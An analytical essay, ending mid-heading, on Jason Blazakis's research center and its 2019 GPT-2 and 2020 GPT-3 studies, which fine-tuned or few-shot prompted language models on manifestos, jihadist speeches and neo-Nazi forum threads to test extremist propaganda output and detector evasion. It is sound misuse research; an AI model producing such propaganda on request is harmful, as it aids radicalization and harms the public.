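# Jason Blazakis on Extremist Misuse of Language Models and Staged Release

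## From terrorist designations to GPT-2: Blazakis, his center and OpenAI's release plan, 2008–2019

Jason Blazakis is a former US State Department official who directs a research center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California: the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC). He specializes in terrorist financing, and since 2019 he has also worked on the misuse of language models, AI systems that produce text. That year, he and two CTEC colleagues, Alex Newhouse and Kris McGuffie, tested whether extremists could use GPT-2, a model built by the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, to produce propaganda. OpenAI was then publishing GPT-2 in steps, smaller versions first, so that people could study the risks before each next step. It called this staged release and included the CTEC study in the report that accompanied the last step.

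### The designations office

Blazakis spent nearly twenty years in government. He was a congressional aide in the 1990s and later an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background studies for Congress. He wrote the service's first report on drone use inside the United States, according to *Jason Blazakis*, a profile by the British defense think tank RUSI. At the State Department, he worked in several bureaus and at the embassy in Kabul. He directed the Counterterrorism Finance and Designations Office from 2008 to 2018, according to the Middlebury Institute's *Jason Blazakis*.

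A terrorist designation is a government's formal listing of a group or person as terrorist. The best-known American list is that of Foreign Terrorist Organizations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO)* (2024), a listed group must be foreign, must engage in terrorism or keep the capability and intent to do so, and must threaten US nationals or the country's security or economic interests. Once the Secretary of State lists a group, anyone under US jurisdiction who knowingly gives it "material support or resources" commits a crime. The Treasury can make banks block the group's assets, and its foreign members can no longer enter the country. Separately, Executive Order 13224 lets the State and Treasury departments freeze the property of individuals as well as groups. In *Jason Blazakis* (2026), an interview with ACAMS Today, a magazine for financial-crime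 specialists, Blazakis recalled that his analysts searched classified and public information and wrote up the case that a candidate met the legal criteria.

Designations freeze relatively little money. By 2013 the Treasury had blocked about $22 million, relating to only 7 of the 59 groups then on the list, according to *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation Process and U.S. Agency Enforcement Actions*, a reprinted report by Congress's audit office. Much of the effect comes from people who choose to avoid anyone connected to a listed person or group. Blazakis's example is a bank that turns away a listed man's relatives, although no government has listed them. The Congressional Research Service also counts stigma, public awareness and the deterring of donations among the consequences. A group that relies partly on donations has to win strangers' sympathy, and a designation makes it riskier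 for them to act on it. Someone whose job was to cut off such groups' money therefore had good reason to follow their propaganda too.

Designations also leave a gap that bears on what CTEC later chose to test. The State Department can list only foreign organizations. In a lecture reported by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, Blazakis complained that none of the 69 organizations then listed had any connection to white supremacy. He wanted the government to use its existing powers against foreign far-right groups with American ties. Those powers do not cover purely domestic extremists, so banks have no list to check for them. He told ACAMS Today that investigators in such cases have to piece together a person's open online activity and any small financial traces they find.

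### CTEC

The Middlebury Institute hired Blazakis as a faculty member in the fall of 2018 and put him in charge of a terrorism research center it had just revived and renamed. He planned three lines of work: threat finance and sanctions, extremist messaging and terrorist use of the internet, and the role of special operations forces. The GPT-2 study belongs to the second. The center, CTEC, now describes its subjects as trust and safety (the protection of users on online platforms), extremism, and emerging threats that cross borders. It employs students as paid research assistants and prepares analysis for government and technology clients. It lists Blazakis as Professor of the Practice of Terrorism Studies and Executive Director, and McGuffie and Newhouse as non-resident senior fellows.

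It is not yet clear whether the center will continue or who will run it. In August 2025 Middlebury's president, Ian Baucom, announced in *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California* that the college would end its residential degree programs there by June 2027, for financial reasons. He promised to keep "all centers that are self-sustaining" but named only one, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A year later Middlebury agreed to sell the campus to Soka University of America and expected the sale to close in September 2026. Soka's *Apply to the Monterey Institute* lists a master's in Nonproliferation and Terrorism Studies, starting in fall 2027, which would preserve the teaching program closest to CTEC's work.

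### What GPT-2 was

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. GPT-2 is a language model, a very large mathematical function that computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a one-line prompt can grow into a page.

The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Training gradually changes them so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next in its training text. People usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters and call their learned values its weights. The weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its maker's involvement. OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

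The results were good for their time but uneven. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced the model, reported that it produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. It repeated itself, changed topic abruptly, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

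Fine-tuning offered more control. It means training a finished model further on chosen texts so that its output takes on their style and content. In a harmless example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then request a review with a given star rating and product category. The same procedure works on any collection of texts, including extremist writings, and anyone who has the weights can carry it out without permission.

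### Why OpenAI held the model back

In February OpenAI published the smallest version, a technical paper and code for generating text. It kept back the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's list of worrying uses included misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing, but not terrorism. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

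Staged release took shape in May, when OpenAI published the second model and explained its reasoning. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the full sequence.

| 2019 | Model released (parameters) | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of outputs from all four models |
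| August | 774 million | First version of the release report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

(OpenAI's posts from the first half of the year give the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. They are the same models.)

The argument for staged release starts from the observation that larger models tend to write coherent text more reliably. If the danger grows with size, researchers can study a small model while the risk is lower and use what they learn to help decide about the next one. Solaiman and colleagues add that the nine months gave the public time to adjust to a world where it is wise to trust written text a little less.

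OpenAI acknowledged in its original announcement that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. By May, one of its arguments for releasing more was that many actors could already train something like the 355-million-parameter model, so withholding it would achieve little. Each release decision therefore depended on estimates of how much harm a model could do and how soon someone else would publish an equivalent.

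### The objections of 2019

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the decision. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly accused OpenAI of hyping its result, spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. In *Dear OpenAI* (2019), an open letter in the online magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang asked the company to publish the full model.

The charge of hype was partly fair. OpenAI had picked its published samples by hand, which it disclosed, and a good sample usually took a few tries. This is less of an obstacle to misuse than it seems, because a propagandist can also throw away bad drafts and needs only the few that work. But the failures do limit volume, because a person has to read everything before it goes out, and production at scale was what OpenAI said it feared.

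The objection that staged release harmed open research is stronger. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims about the largest model or use its weights to build tools that detect synthetic (model-written) text. In May, OpenAI partly addressed this with the dataset of outputs, which had about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, enough for some work on detection and bias. But no one outside the partnerships could use it to examine or fine-tune the large models.

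Zhang's letter addressed the main argument for delay by comparing GPT-2 with Photoshop. He argued that people learned to doubt pictures because the software was everywhere and everyone knew what it could do. OpenAI also wanted the public to adapt, but thought this would go better if the strongest tool arrived late. The 2019 release did not measure whether people can learn caution from warnings or only from exposure, so it could not show which of them was right.

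The objection that others would simply copy the model was the easiest to test, and within months researchers outside OpenAI had built their own versions. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his, but decided against it after talking with other researchers. He explained in June that he cared less about GPT-2 itself than about the habit of caution, which laboratories would need once somebody built a truly dangerous model. In August, days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replication of the 1.5-billion model, using cloud computing that they valued at about $50,000. Solaiman and colleagues note that they did this partly to show that it could be done.

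From then on, anyone with the skill to run a full-size model could download one, more than two months before OpenAI's own final release. That considerably weakens the case for the last stage of the delay. It weakens the case for the earlier stages less, because about six months had passed between the announcement and the first public copy. Leahy's choice also suggests that OpenAI's example had some influence on at least one person who was free to ignore it. Solaiman and colleagues also point to laboratories that took similar care with their own models, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which released their Grover model in increments. By November the OpenAI team accepted that secrecy could not protect a model whose design it had already described. The value of the delay then depended largely on what researchers had learned in the meantime.

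### The partnerships

To learn something about the larger models before the public had them, OpenAI shared them with selected outsiders. It settled on four partner institutions, each with its own question:

- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by a model.
- The University of Oregon developed "bias probes" to examine prejudice in GPT-2's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, and whether a detector built for one model works on another.
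- CTEC studied how terrorists and extremists could misuse the model online.

Partners signed a non-commercial legal agreement under which OpenAI provided the model for research, used a secure interface to request text from the larger models, or did both. With only the interface, a partner could try prompts and read the results but could not fine-tune a model, and fine-tuning was central to CTEC's planned experiment. Solaiman and colleagues describe long negotiations over the terms, and OpenAI published a generic version of the agreement for others to reuse.

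OpenAI had another reason to look for help. Its staff sorted possible abusers into three tiers: people with little skill, people with moderate programming ability, and well-funded groups with long-term agendas, such as state-sponsored hackers. OpenAI said that it could not devote significant resources to fighting the top tier, and it cited its work with CTEC and Cornell as a way of supporting defenses there. Terrorist propagandists do not fit easily in that tier, because few have anything like a state's resources, and OpenAI described the lowest tier as possibly "ideologically motivated". An extremist group's ability to misuse GPT-2 therefore depended heavily on how much skill and money that would take.

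The August version of the release report has eight authors, none of them from CTEC. The November version lists fifteen in descending order of contribution, with Newhouse twelfth, Blazakis thirteenth and McGuffie fourteenth, and includes CTEC's research in a separate appendix. Blazakis is therefore a co-author of OpenAI's account of staged release, but its main argument was published before he was listed as an author.

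## The 2019 experiment: GPT-2 as a source of extremist propaganda

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie published their experiment in October 2019 under the title *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*. They wanted to know whether GPT-2 could give extremists a cheap and steady supply of text consistent with their ideology.

### Comments more than fake news

Much of the worry about GPT-2 in 2019 concerned fake news. The CTEC authors thought extremists might care less about false stories than about commentary on real events. Extremists try to swamp conversations under popular YouTube videos, on Reddit and 4chan, and in Facebook groups. Comments for this purpose only have to be roughly related to the original post, and their ideological slant and number may matter more than their content.

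The authors expected extremists to use such text to introduce possible recruits to an ideology, and to drop very extreme passages into ordinary conversations as a signal to people who already belonged.

High-volume posting was not new. The Middlebury Campus' *Middlebury alums talk online extremism* (2020), a student newspaper's report of a talk by McGuffie and Newhouse, mentions one account that posted 50,000 times in 12 hours, more than once a second. But a simple bot repeats itself, and platforms can filter repeated text. The CTEC authors assumed that a fine-tuned model would keep the ideology of its source texts while varying the wording.

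Signaling to members is probably the harder of the two uses. McGuffie explained in the talk that extremists pack references to several ideologies into a short phrase and change their vocabulary to avoid takedowns. Members follow this code easily, so they might well notice a comment that got it wrong, while a newcomer would have no way to tell.

### Four collections, four models

The authors assembled four collections of text and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each:

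- The white supremacist collection held the manifestos of five men who had carried out or attempted mass shootings.
- The jihadist collection held several years of speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, in English translation.
- The anarchist collection held 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine and an introductory book.
- The Marxist-Leninist collection held older works of political philosophy, including books by Lenin and Mao, and a treatise from the Shining Path, a Peruvian insurgent group.

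The collections differ in how well they test the threat. The first two consist of what violent extremists wrote or said to win support. The researchers found little recent material from violent Marxist-Leninists, so they used classic texts and added Muammar Gaddafi's *Green Book*, which rejected communism as well as capitalism. A model that can imitate Lenin has learned a style of political theory that few recruiters today would use in a comment on a video.

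McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, a later CTEC paper that Blazakis did not co-write, recalled that training on the attackers' manifestos took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer. They had chosen the computer to match what a group without a state sponsor could afford. They also called each model brittle because nobody could easily turn the white supremacist one into a jihadist one. This limitation would matter little to a group with a single ideology.

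A more serious limitation for the threat model is that the output always kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto. The authors had worried about floods of short comments, which people do not usually write in that style. The experiment therefore tested whether GPT-2 could absorb an ideology, but not whether it could produce the kind of text the authors thought extremists most wanted.

To get material for analysis, the authors gave every model the same neutral prompt, an unfinished sentence about the greatest danger in the world. They used the last sentence of each output as the next prompt, repeated this three times, and joined the four pieces into one text. They made about 50 such texts with each model, plus several dozen without any prompt. Because only one sentence carried over each time, the model had no access to the rest of its earlier argument. If the joined text stayed on one ideological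 line, that was mostly due to the fine-tuning.

### Word counts in place of an ideology score

The authors acknowledged that measuring an "ideology score" is difficult and imprecise. They used the vocabulary of the texts as a stand-in.

Their first measure was tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which picks out the words that set one document apart from others. In its simplest form, an analyst counts how often a word occurs in a document and multiplies the count by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number containing the word. With four documents, a word that occurs in all of them scores zero, because log(4/4) is zero, while a word that is frequent in one and absent from the other three scores high.

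The authors listed the ten top-scoring terms for each model. The unmodified GPT-2 produced terms from many unrelated subjects. Each fine-tuned model's terms matched its ideology, and the authors concluded that GPT-2 picks up the nuances of an ideology "relatively quickly".

They also used two methods that sort texts by topic. Latent Semantic Analysis condenses a large table of word counts so that texts with similar vocabulary end up close together. The researchers used it to assign every output to one of four topics, and the outputs clustered clearly by ideology. Latent Dirichlet Allocation treats every text as a mixture of topics, each with its own typical words, and infers the topics that would best explain the texts.

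The second method gave a less clear result. The researchers reported that right-wing extremism was the only topic that was not immediately apparent, but their published word lists look less distinct than that. One topic is clearly Marxist-Leninist and another jihadist. A third consists mostly of everyday words such as "say", "time" and "make". The fourth mixes "european" and "nation" with "anarchist", so it seems to blend two ideologies that the experiment was meant to keep apart. White supremacist text was arguably the most pressing case in 2019, and on this measure it was among the hardest to identify.

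Vocabulary also doesn't reliably show what a text is arguing. The authors describe an output of the white supremacist model that attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to hostility toward Islam. They traced the lapse to a manifesto whose author had set out his opponents' case to refute it, so the model had learned both sides of the argument. Counting words would not reveal this, since both sides use much the same words.

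The four samples the authors printed are similarly uneven. The Marxist-Leninist one is fluent party prose. The jihadist one has the right religious vocabulary but contains garbled names and sentences that make no sense. Most of the anarchist one reads like a newspaper column on income inequality, with statistics, and little of it is recognizably anarchist.

The authors also did not report checking whether the models copied their training text. A model that has seen a small collection many times can reproduce whole passages, and copied passages would score very well on every measure in the study. This matters because an extremist who wants copies of a manifesto does not need a language model. The authors reported 500 "training epochs" for each model and said they had chosen the number to prevent overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorize its training text. An epoch normally means one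 complete pass through the collection, and 500 passes through a few manifestos would encourage memorization. The authors may have meant 500 training steps, which are much smaller. A search for long word sequences shared by the outputs and the sources would have shown whether the models were copying.

### The readers who never appeared

No human reader judged the texts in the October study, so the authors announced two further projects. Linguists at the Middlebury Institute would look for contradictions, odd stylistic habits and other signs of machine authorship. A survey would ask experts on extremism and ordinary readers to tell real texts from synthetic ones, rate their coherence and fluency, and describe their arguments.

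Neither project seems to have led to a publication. In March 2020, The Middlebury Campus reported that professors of linguistics and political science were involved in the work, but gave no results. When McGuffie and Newhouse summarized the GPT-2 findings that September, they called the manifestos "convincing" without citing any reader survey. Newhouse includes the GPT-3 paper but neither of the promised studies in *Research*, a selective list of work on his website.

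The clearest sign comes from another research group's paper, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, 2024), which called the credibility of synthetic extremist text an unanswered question and offered the first rigorous test of it. Experts judged AI-generated imitations of paragraphs from Islamic State magazines and of posts from forums for "incels", men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners and some of whom promote violence against women. The texts received high credibility scores and confused leading specialists. This result supports CTEC's general suspicion from five years earlier, but it does not show that the GPT-2 texts of 2019 would have fooled the same people.

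The missing survey also creates a problem for OpenAI's report, in which Solaiman and colleagues wrote that CTEC had "confirmed" that fine-tuning GPT-2 on narrower datasets tends to make its text seem more human. The published study tested the text only with an automatic detector, so it contains no evidence about how human the text seemed to people. Either CTEC had shared results that it never published, or OpenAI's team described the detector's mistakes as if they showed how people perceived the text.

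Even if readers had taken the generated texts for the work of real extremists, this would not have shown that the texts were persuasive, because a reader can believe an extremist wrote a post and still find it repellent. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare people's views before and after reading, which CTEC did not plan to do.

### The Grover test

The detector was Grover, a model from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington that can both write and recognize fake news. Its makers reported 92% accuracy on text from Grover models. They also warned that it might do badly on text from an unfamiliar generator, though it improved quickly with a few examples.

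CTEC ran Grover on its models' output without first training it on examples from those models, a difficult case called zero-shot detection. It used the public web version and a small sample. Grover was much less accurate on the fine-tuned text than on ordinary GPT-2 text. OpenAI saw a milder drop in a harmless setting. After it fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simple detectors fell from between 83% and 85% to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors of this kind often rely on quirks of the generator they were trained on, and fine-tuning changes those quirks.

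CTEC's researchers concluded that detecting synthetic extremist text in real time "remains unrealistic". Grover missed most of the synthetic texts but labeled nearly all the human texts correctly. The researchers argued that if a detector this reliable on human writing flags even one or two percent of the posts from one network of accounts, analysts have reasonable grounds to suspect that the network is using a language model.

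Suppose, for example, that a network publishes 1,000 synthetic posts and the detector catches 2% of them, or 20. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human posts, it would flag one post from a network of human writers that published the same number. Twenty flags against one is a strong signal, even though the detector missed 980 synthetic posts. But if it wrongly flags 2% of human posts, it would also flag 20 from the human network, and an analyst could not use the flags to tell the two networks apart.

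So the argument depends almost entirely on the error rate for human text, and a small sample cannot show that this rate is very low. If a detector makes no mistakes on 50 human texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the detector would have to classify about 3,000 human texts without a mistake. CTEC's "near-100%" result is encouraging, but it is consistent both with an error rate low enough for the method to work and with one high enough for it to fail.

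Mixing synthetic posts with human ones also weakens the signal. If only 100 of a network's 1,000 posts are synthetic, the careful detector in the example flags about two of them and one human post. That makes three flags, compared with the usual one for human posts alone, and the difference could easily be chance. Errors on human text may also cluster, because people who post in clumsy translation or keep reusing a slogan could repeatedly set off the detector without using a model.

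In August, OpenAI expected that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in actual use, with very few false alarms. Existing methods had accuracy rates in the low to mid 90s. OpenAI's own detector for the largest GPT-2 reached about 95% in November, which the company considered too low to use alone.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI was considering how to judge individual posts, where each error silences a person or lets a fake through, while CTEC proposed counting flags across a network and then having experts review the results. OpenAI also recommended combining detectors with human judgment and metadata, such as the timing of posts and the number of accounts that share an internet address. Posting more than once a second, for example, reveals that an account is automated, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

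### The decision to release

In August OpenAI had said that findings from a partner could change its plan to publish the full model. CTEC then reported potential for misuse, but OpenAI still published the model in November. Its announcement listed CTEC's result second among five findings and said CTEC had found that "extremist groups can use GPT-2 for misuse". This overstated the result, since the experiment had shown only that three researchers could do so.

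OpenAI compared this with what it found by monitoring public websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported some talk of misuse after the February announcement. They attributed it to press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit plans, no clear sharing of malicious code, and no large-scale misuse. By November it had seen people discuss spam and phishing without writing any code for them.

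The report's three tiers of malicious actor help explain how OpenAI interpreted this. OpenAI judged the unskilled lowest tier a less immediate threat than it had first thought. Programmers in the middle tier had already built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and the chat service Discord, but OpenAI expected them to need time to turn such tools into a working malicious product. It could see little of what the top tier did, but it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

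CTEC's experiment belongs in the middle tier. It required some programming, a rented computer and half a day, which an extremist group with one competent volunteer could have managed. Finding a person with the skill and the interest was a bigger obstacle than money. OpenAI warned that an easy public interface for producing text in bulk would open misuse to unskilled people.

The two findings do not conflict on their face, since CTEC found that extremists could produce this sort of text and OpenAI found little sign that anyone was trying. But CTEC's detection result makes OpenAI's finding less reassuring. If detectors miss most text from fine-tuned models, nobody should expect to notice that text in circulation, and a group that trained a model in private would leave no trace on public forums. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Its evidence is better on the earlier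 steps, because people who want to learn a new tool tend to ask questions and share code, and OpenAI saw almost none of that on public forums.

When the Middlebury Institute announced the study, it described the most radical communities as among the earliest adopters of new information technology and predicted that language models would "likely become one of the main tools" of extremist information campaigns. OpenAI's monitoring in 2019 suggested that this was unlikely in the near term. The experiment could not settle this disagreement over the forecast because it tested only what a model can do.

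OpenAI had several reasons for releasing the full model. In Cornell's survey, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version that was already public, and OpenAI considered the increase small. Others could build a similar model, and by then some had. Having the weights would help researchers who worked on detection. OpenAI also wanted to complete the staged release as a test case for later developers.

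CTEC's result had little bearing on this choice. The question in November was how much harm the largest model would add to the smaller ones that anyone could already download. Cornell compared the sizes, but CTEC did not do so in its published study or state which size it fine-tuned. If the 774-million-parameter model could already produce the propaganda, withholding the largest one would not have prevented it. If only the largest could, the finding would have been a strong argument for delay. To guide a staged release, CTEC would have had to repeat the experiment at every size.

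OpenAI had some control over what its partners published. According to the report's summary of the partnership agreement, partners had to submit a manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. Nothing suggests that OpenAI softened CTEC's conclusions, which were alarming enough to be awkward for a company about to publish the model.

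### Doha, and Blazakis's own view

Blazakis presented the work in Qatar that October at the Global Security Forum, an annual conference of officials, researchers and journalists. The agenda in Defense One's *LIVESTREAM* (2019) lists him on an October 16 panel on disinformation and legislation, with an Estonian member of parliament and officials from Sweden's civil contingencies agency and the FBI. According to the Middlebury Institute's *Blazakis at Soufan Center Forum Doha*, he discussed CTEC's evaluation of language models, which pointed to a possibly "significantly altered threat landscape" for extremist propaganda. The Institute's short summary does not mention release policy.

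Blazakis seems to have made no public statement of his own on staged release. The CTEC study makes no recommendation about whether OpenAI should publish the model. He co-authored the November report, which defends the process and calls for better ways of weighing such decisions, but the report does not identify which views came from him.

The closest thing to a CTEC position comes from an online discussion of OpenAI's August announcement. A user called newhaus1994, writing as a member of the center and probably Newhouse, said he and his team generally supported open-sourcing technology. He hoped their research would help people deal with models that were already public, and did not want it to become an argument for withholding models. He thought concentrating the technology in a few hands would make matters worse, because states and sophisticated groups could build their own models while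 the public could not study the problem. He also expected to see the effects of automated propaganda within months. It is unknown whether Blazakis agreed.

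## The GPT-3 study of 2020 and release through a controlled service

CTEC tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, a year later. Blazakis still directed the center but was not an author this time. According to CTEC, McGuffie, by then its deputy director, and Newhouse, its digital research lead, did the research and wrote the report. They published it in September 2020.

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, an online service that returns the model's text in response to a user's request, and had not released the model's weights. OpenAI (2020) named the Middlebury Institute among the first users of the API's private test version, and McGuffie and Newhouse wrote that OpenAI's academic access program had made their project possible. Few others could have repeated the work at the time. Tens of thousands of people had applied to the program, but OpenAI started with very few researchers and gave priority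 to work on fairness and representation.

### A few examples instead of training

Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the attackers' manifestos had taken 10 to 12 hours. GPT-3 needed only few-shot prompting, which means including a few examples of the desired text in the request. A language model continues the text it receives, so after three questions with conspiracist answers, it is more likely to give a conspiracist answer to a fourth. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so a minute later another user can steer the same model toward a different ideology with different examples.

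McGuffie and Newhouse described the new method as faster "by several magnitudes". It took "a few seconds" instead of ten hours, which makes it around 10,000 times faster. That figure leaves out the time it takes to find suitable examples, but a few posts are much easier to collect than a training set.

The drop in the skill required probably mattered more than the gain in speed, since anyone with access and a few typical posts could now try. OpenAI had built the kind of easy interface it had warned about in 2019, though it still decided who could use it. Running a model of this size independently would have taken the resources of a large company.

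### What the authors asked for

McGuffie and Newhouse took most of their prompts from the far right, whereas the GPT-2 study had covered four ideologies. They tried five kinds of text.

The researchers began by asking GPT-3 factual questions without giving it any examples. It answered in neutral terms about the QAnon conspiracy theory, the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division and the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. The researchers called the Wagner answers "generally correct", which was generous, because the printed sample describes the group's commander as a member of the Russian parliament, where he never held a seat.

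The model learned about such groups from its training data, which CREST, a British research center on security threats, estimated at roughly 500 billion words. OpenAI later admitted in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had at first seen GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic text as aggressively as it might have. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of language models' training data, found that about one in 2,000 sampled documents was extremist, though the true share may be higher. If the same share applied to GPT-3's training words, about 250 million would have come from extremist texts.

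The researchers then repeated their questions about QAnon, this time putting three conspiracist answers before them. The model's answers changed from neutral to consistently conspiracist. This is the best-controlled comparison in the study because only the examples changed, but it covers just a handful of questions.

The third test used threads from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that gave rise to Atomwaffen and closed in 2017. GPT-3 continued conversations in several voices and could start new threads from a one-line description. It could not process a whole thread that had run for years, because requests were limited in length. Still, the test filled a gap in the GPT-2 experiment, which had not produced any short exchanges.

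They also gave the model two real antisemitic posts in Russian and then described further posts in English. It wrote them in Russian with the intended slant, though with more grammatical mistakes than it made in English. Finally, they returned to manifestos and gave the model the opening paragraph of a real one, from which it produced polemics in several styles. They did not report checking any of the output for passages copied from the training data.

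To avoid cherry-picking, McGuffie and Newhouse printed only texts from their first or second attempt at a prompt. This is stricter than OpenAI's hand-picking of GPT-2 samples, but it does not show how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)², so a model that fails half the time would produce a usable sample for three prompts out of four. McGuffie and Newhouse also did not report how many prompts they tried and left out.

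### Four features of radicalizing content

By radicalization, McGuffie and Newhouse meant a process in which people become increasingly committed to violent extremism. They took four features of content that can advance it from earlier research and wrote prompts to see whether GPT-3 could reproduce them:

- **Group identity.** The content offers several viewpoints within a narrow ideology, which attracts newcomers and cuts believers off from other opinions.
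- **The appearance of a large movement.** Many people seem to take part, even if the real movement is small.
- **Anonymity.** People post more often when nobody knows who they are, and they find it harder to tell which posts are synthetic.
- **Steady transmission of narratives.** The content regularly repeats the same knowledge and stories, especially ones that arouse moral anger.

A single sample can show only part of this. A generated thread with eight voices suggests a group identity, and its story can be consistent with the ideology. But anonymity depends on the forum where the text is posted, and the appearance of a large movement depends on how many posts there are and who seems to have written them. To test whether synthetic posts could create that appearance, the authors would have had to fill a forum with them and watch how people reacted, which would have raised ethical problems.

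### From convincing text to radicalized readers

McGuffie and Newhouse titled one part of their report "Output Reveals Radicalization Efficacy" without measuring the output's effect on anyone. They did not score the texts on the four features or survey any readers. Their evidence that the output would pass in far-right communities was their own judgment as specialists, made knowing which words the model had written.

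For such a text to radicalize someone, an extremist has to post it where susceptible people will read it, and moderators have to leave it up. Readers have to think fellow believers wrote it, and it has to radicalize them more than the human posts already there. Iron March produced several violent groups with human writers alone, so synthetic text adds to the danger mainly where writers are scarce or where the volume of text itself has an effect.

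The authors were more careful about this elsewhere in the report. They acknowledged that nobody could say precisely how much the internet contributes to violent extremism and that much of the research consisted of case studies. They thought extremists' distrust of outsiders might make synthetic text less effective, but they also feared that it could easily flood people who distrust all established media. They ended by recommending a survey of how believable and effective such text is, similar to the one CTEC had announced in 2019.

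### Baele's expert survey

Stephane Baele, a political scientist now at UCLouvain in Belgium, studied whether a language model could help produce believable extremist text. His team fine-tuned a model on extremist writings, paired it with a human editor, and used only the time and resources that an extremist group might have. In a 2022 guide for CREST, he reported that much of the output was junk. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the group's jargon corrected small mistakes, and longer texts needed more correction.

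The experts in the team's survey had published research on the language of Islamic State magazines or of incel forums. Before they knew that any text was synthetic, they attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group in 87% of evaluations and the genuine ones in 86%. When the researchers told them that a model had written some of the texts, the experts were only slightly better than chance at identifying which ones, and they had little confidence in their answers.

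This is far better evidence than CTEC had, since the judges were independent and the survey included genuine texts for comparison. It is less certain whether the same passages would fool members of the group, who use the language every day. Annotators in a later study of synthetic hate speech, *PersonaHate* (2026), also found a substantial share of it hard to distinguish from human writing.

Baele's results also qualify CTEC's claim that a few examples are enough. He argued that a propagandist would still have to fine-tune a model to mass-produce convincing extremist prose, because each group has its own vocabulary and notices mistakes. His team did not publish a direct comparison of fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, so the size of the difference is unclear. His survey, like CTEC's study, did not measure persuasion.

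### Strong safeguards and unregulated copies

McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's preventive measures strong. They thought the main danger was "unregulated copycat technology", meaning similar models without filters or supervision, which they expected extremists to weaponize with little effort.

OpenAI's measures in 2020 applied mainly to people and their projects. The company approved users, reviewed each application before it went live, and promised to end access for harmful uses, including radicalization. The model still wrote the extremist texts that CTEC requested. Because CTEC had OpenAI's permission, the study could not show whether an extremist would have obtained an account or how soon OpenAI would have noticed. The authors based their praise on the system's design and had not tried to get past its controls.

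In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) give a reason for some doubt by identifying the model that Baele's team fine-tuned as GPT-3. OpenAI had never released GPT-3's weights, so the team would have had to fine-tune it through OpenAI's own service.

Even so, API access gives a developer far more control than staged release does. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2's weights once people had downloaded them. With an API, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and the developer can record requests, limit their number, add filters and close accounts. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to cut off state-linked hackers who were using its models. If those hackers had held the weights, they could have kept using the models on their own machines.

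OpenAI chose an API partly for safety. It also wanted income for its research, and it argued that few outsiders could afford to run such large models themselves. Because the API was both safer and something OpenAI could charge for, it is hard to tell from this choice how much weight the company gave to safety.

By running the API, OpenAI also learned things about misuse that it could not have learned by watching public forums, its approach in 2019. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. Many were doing things it had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of outputs for fear of long misleading articles, but found that this had little effect on violations. It came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk, much as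 CTEC's researchers had suspected about comments in 2019. OpenAI published no count of extremist cases, so outsiders could not tell how often anyone had tried what CTEC demonstrated. It had recently ended its waiting list, so it relied more on catching misuse than on choosing its users.

### After GPT-3

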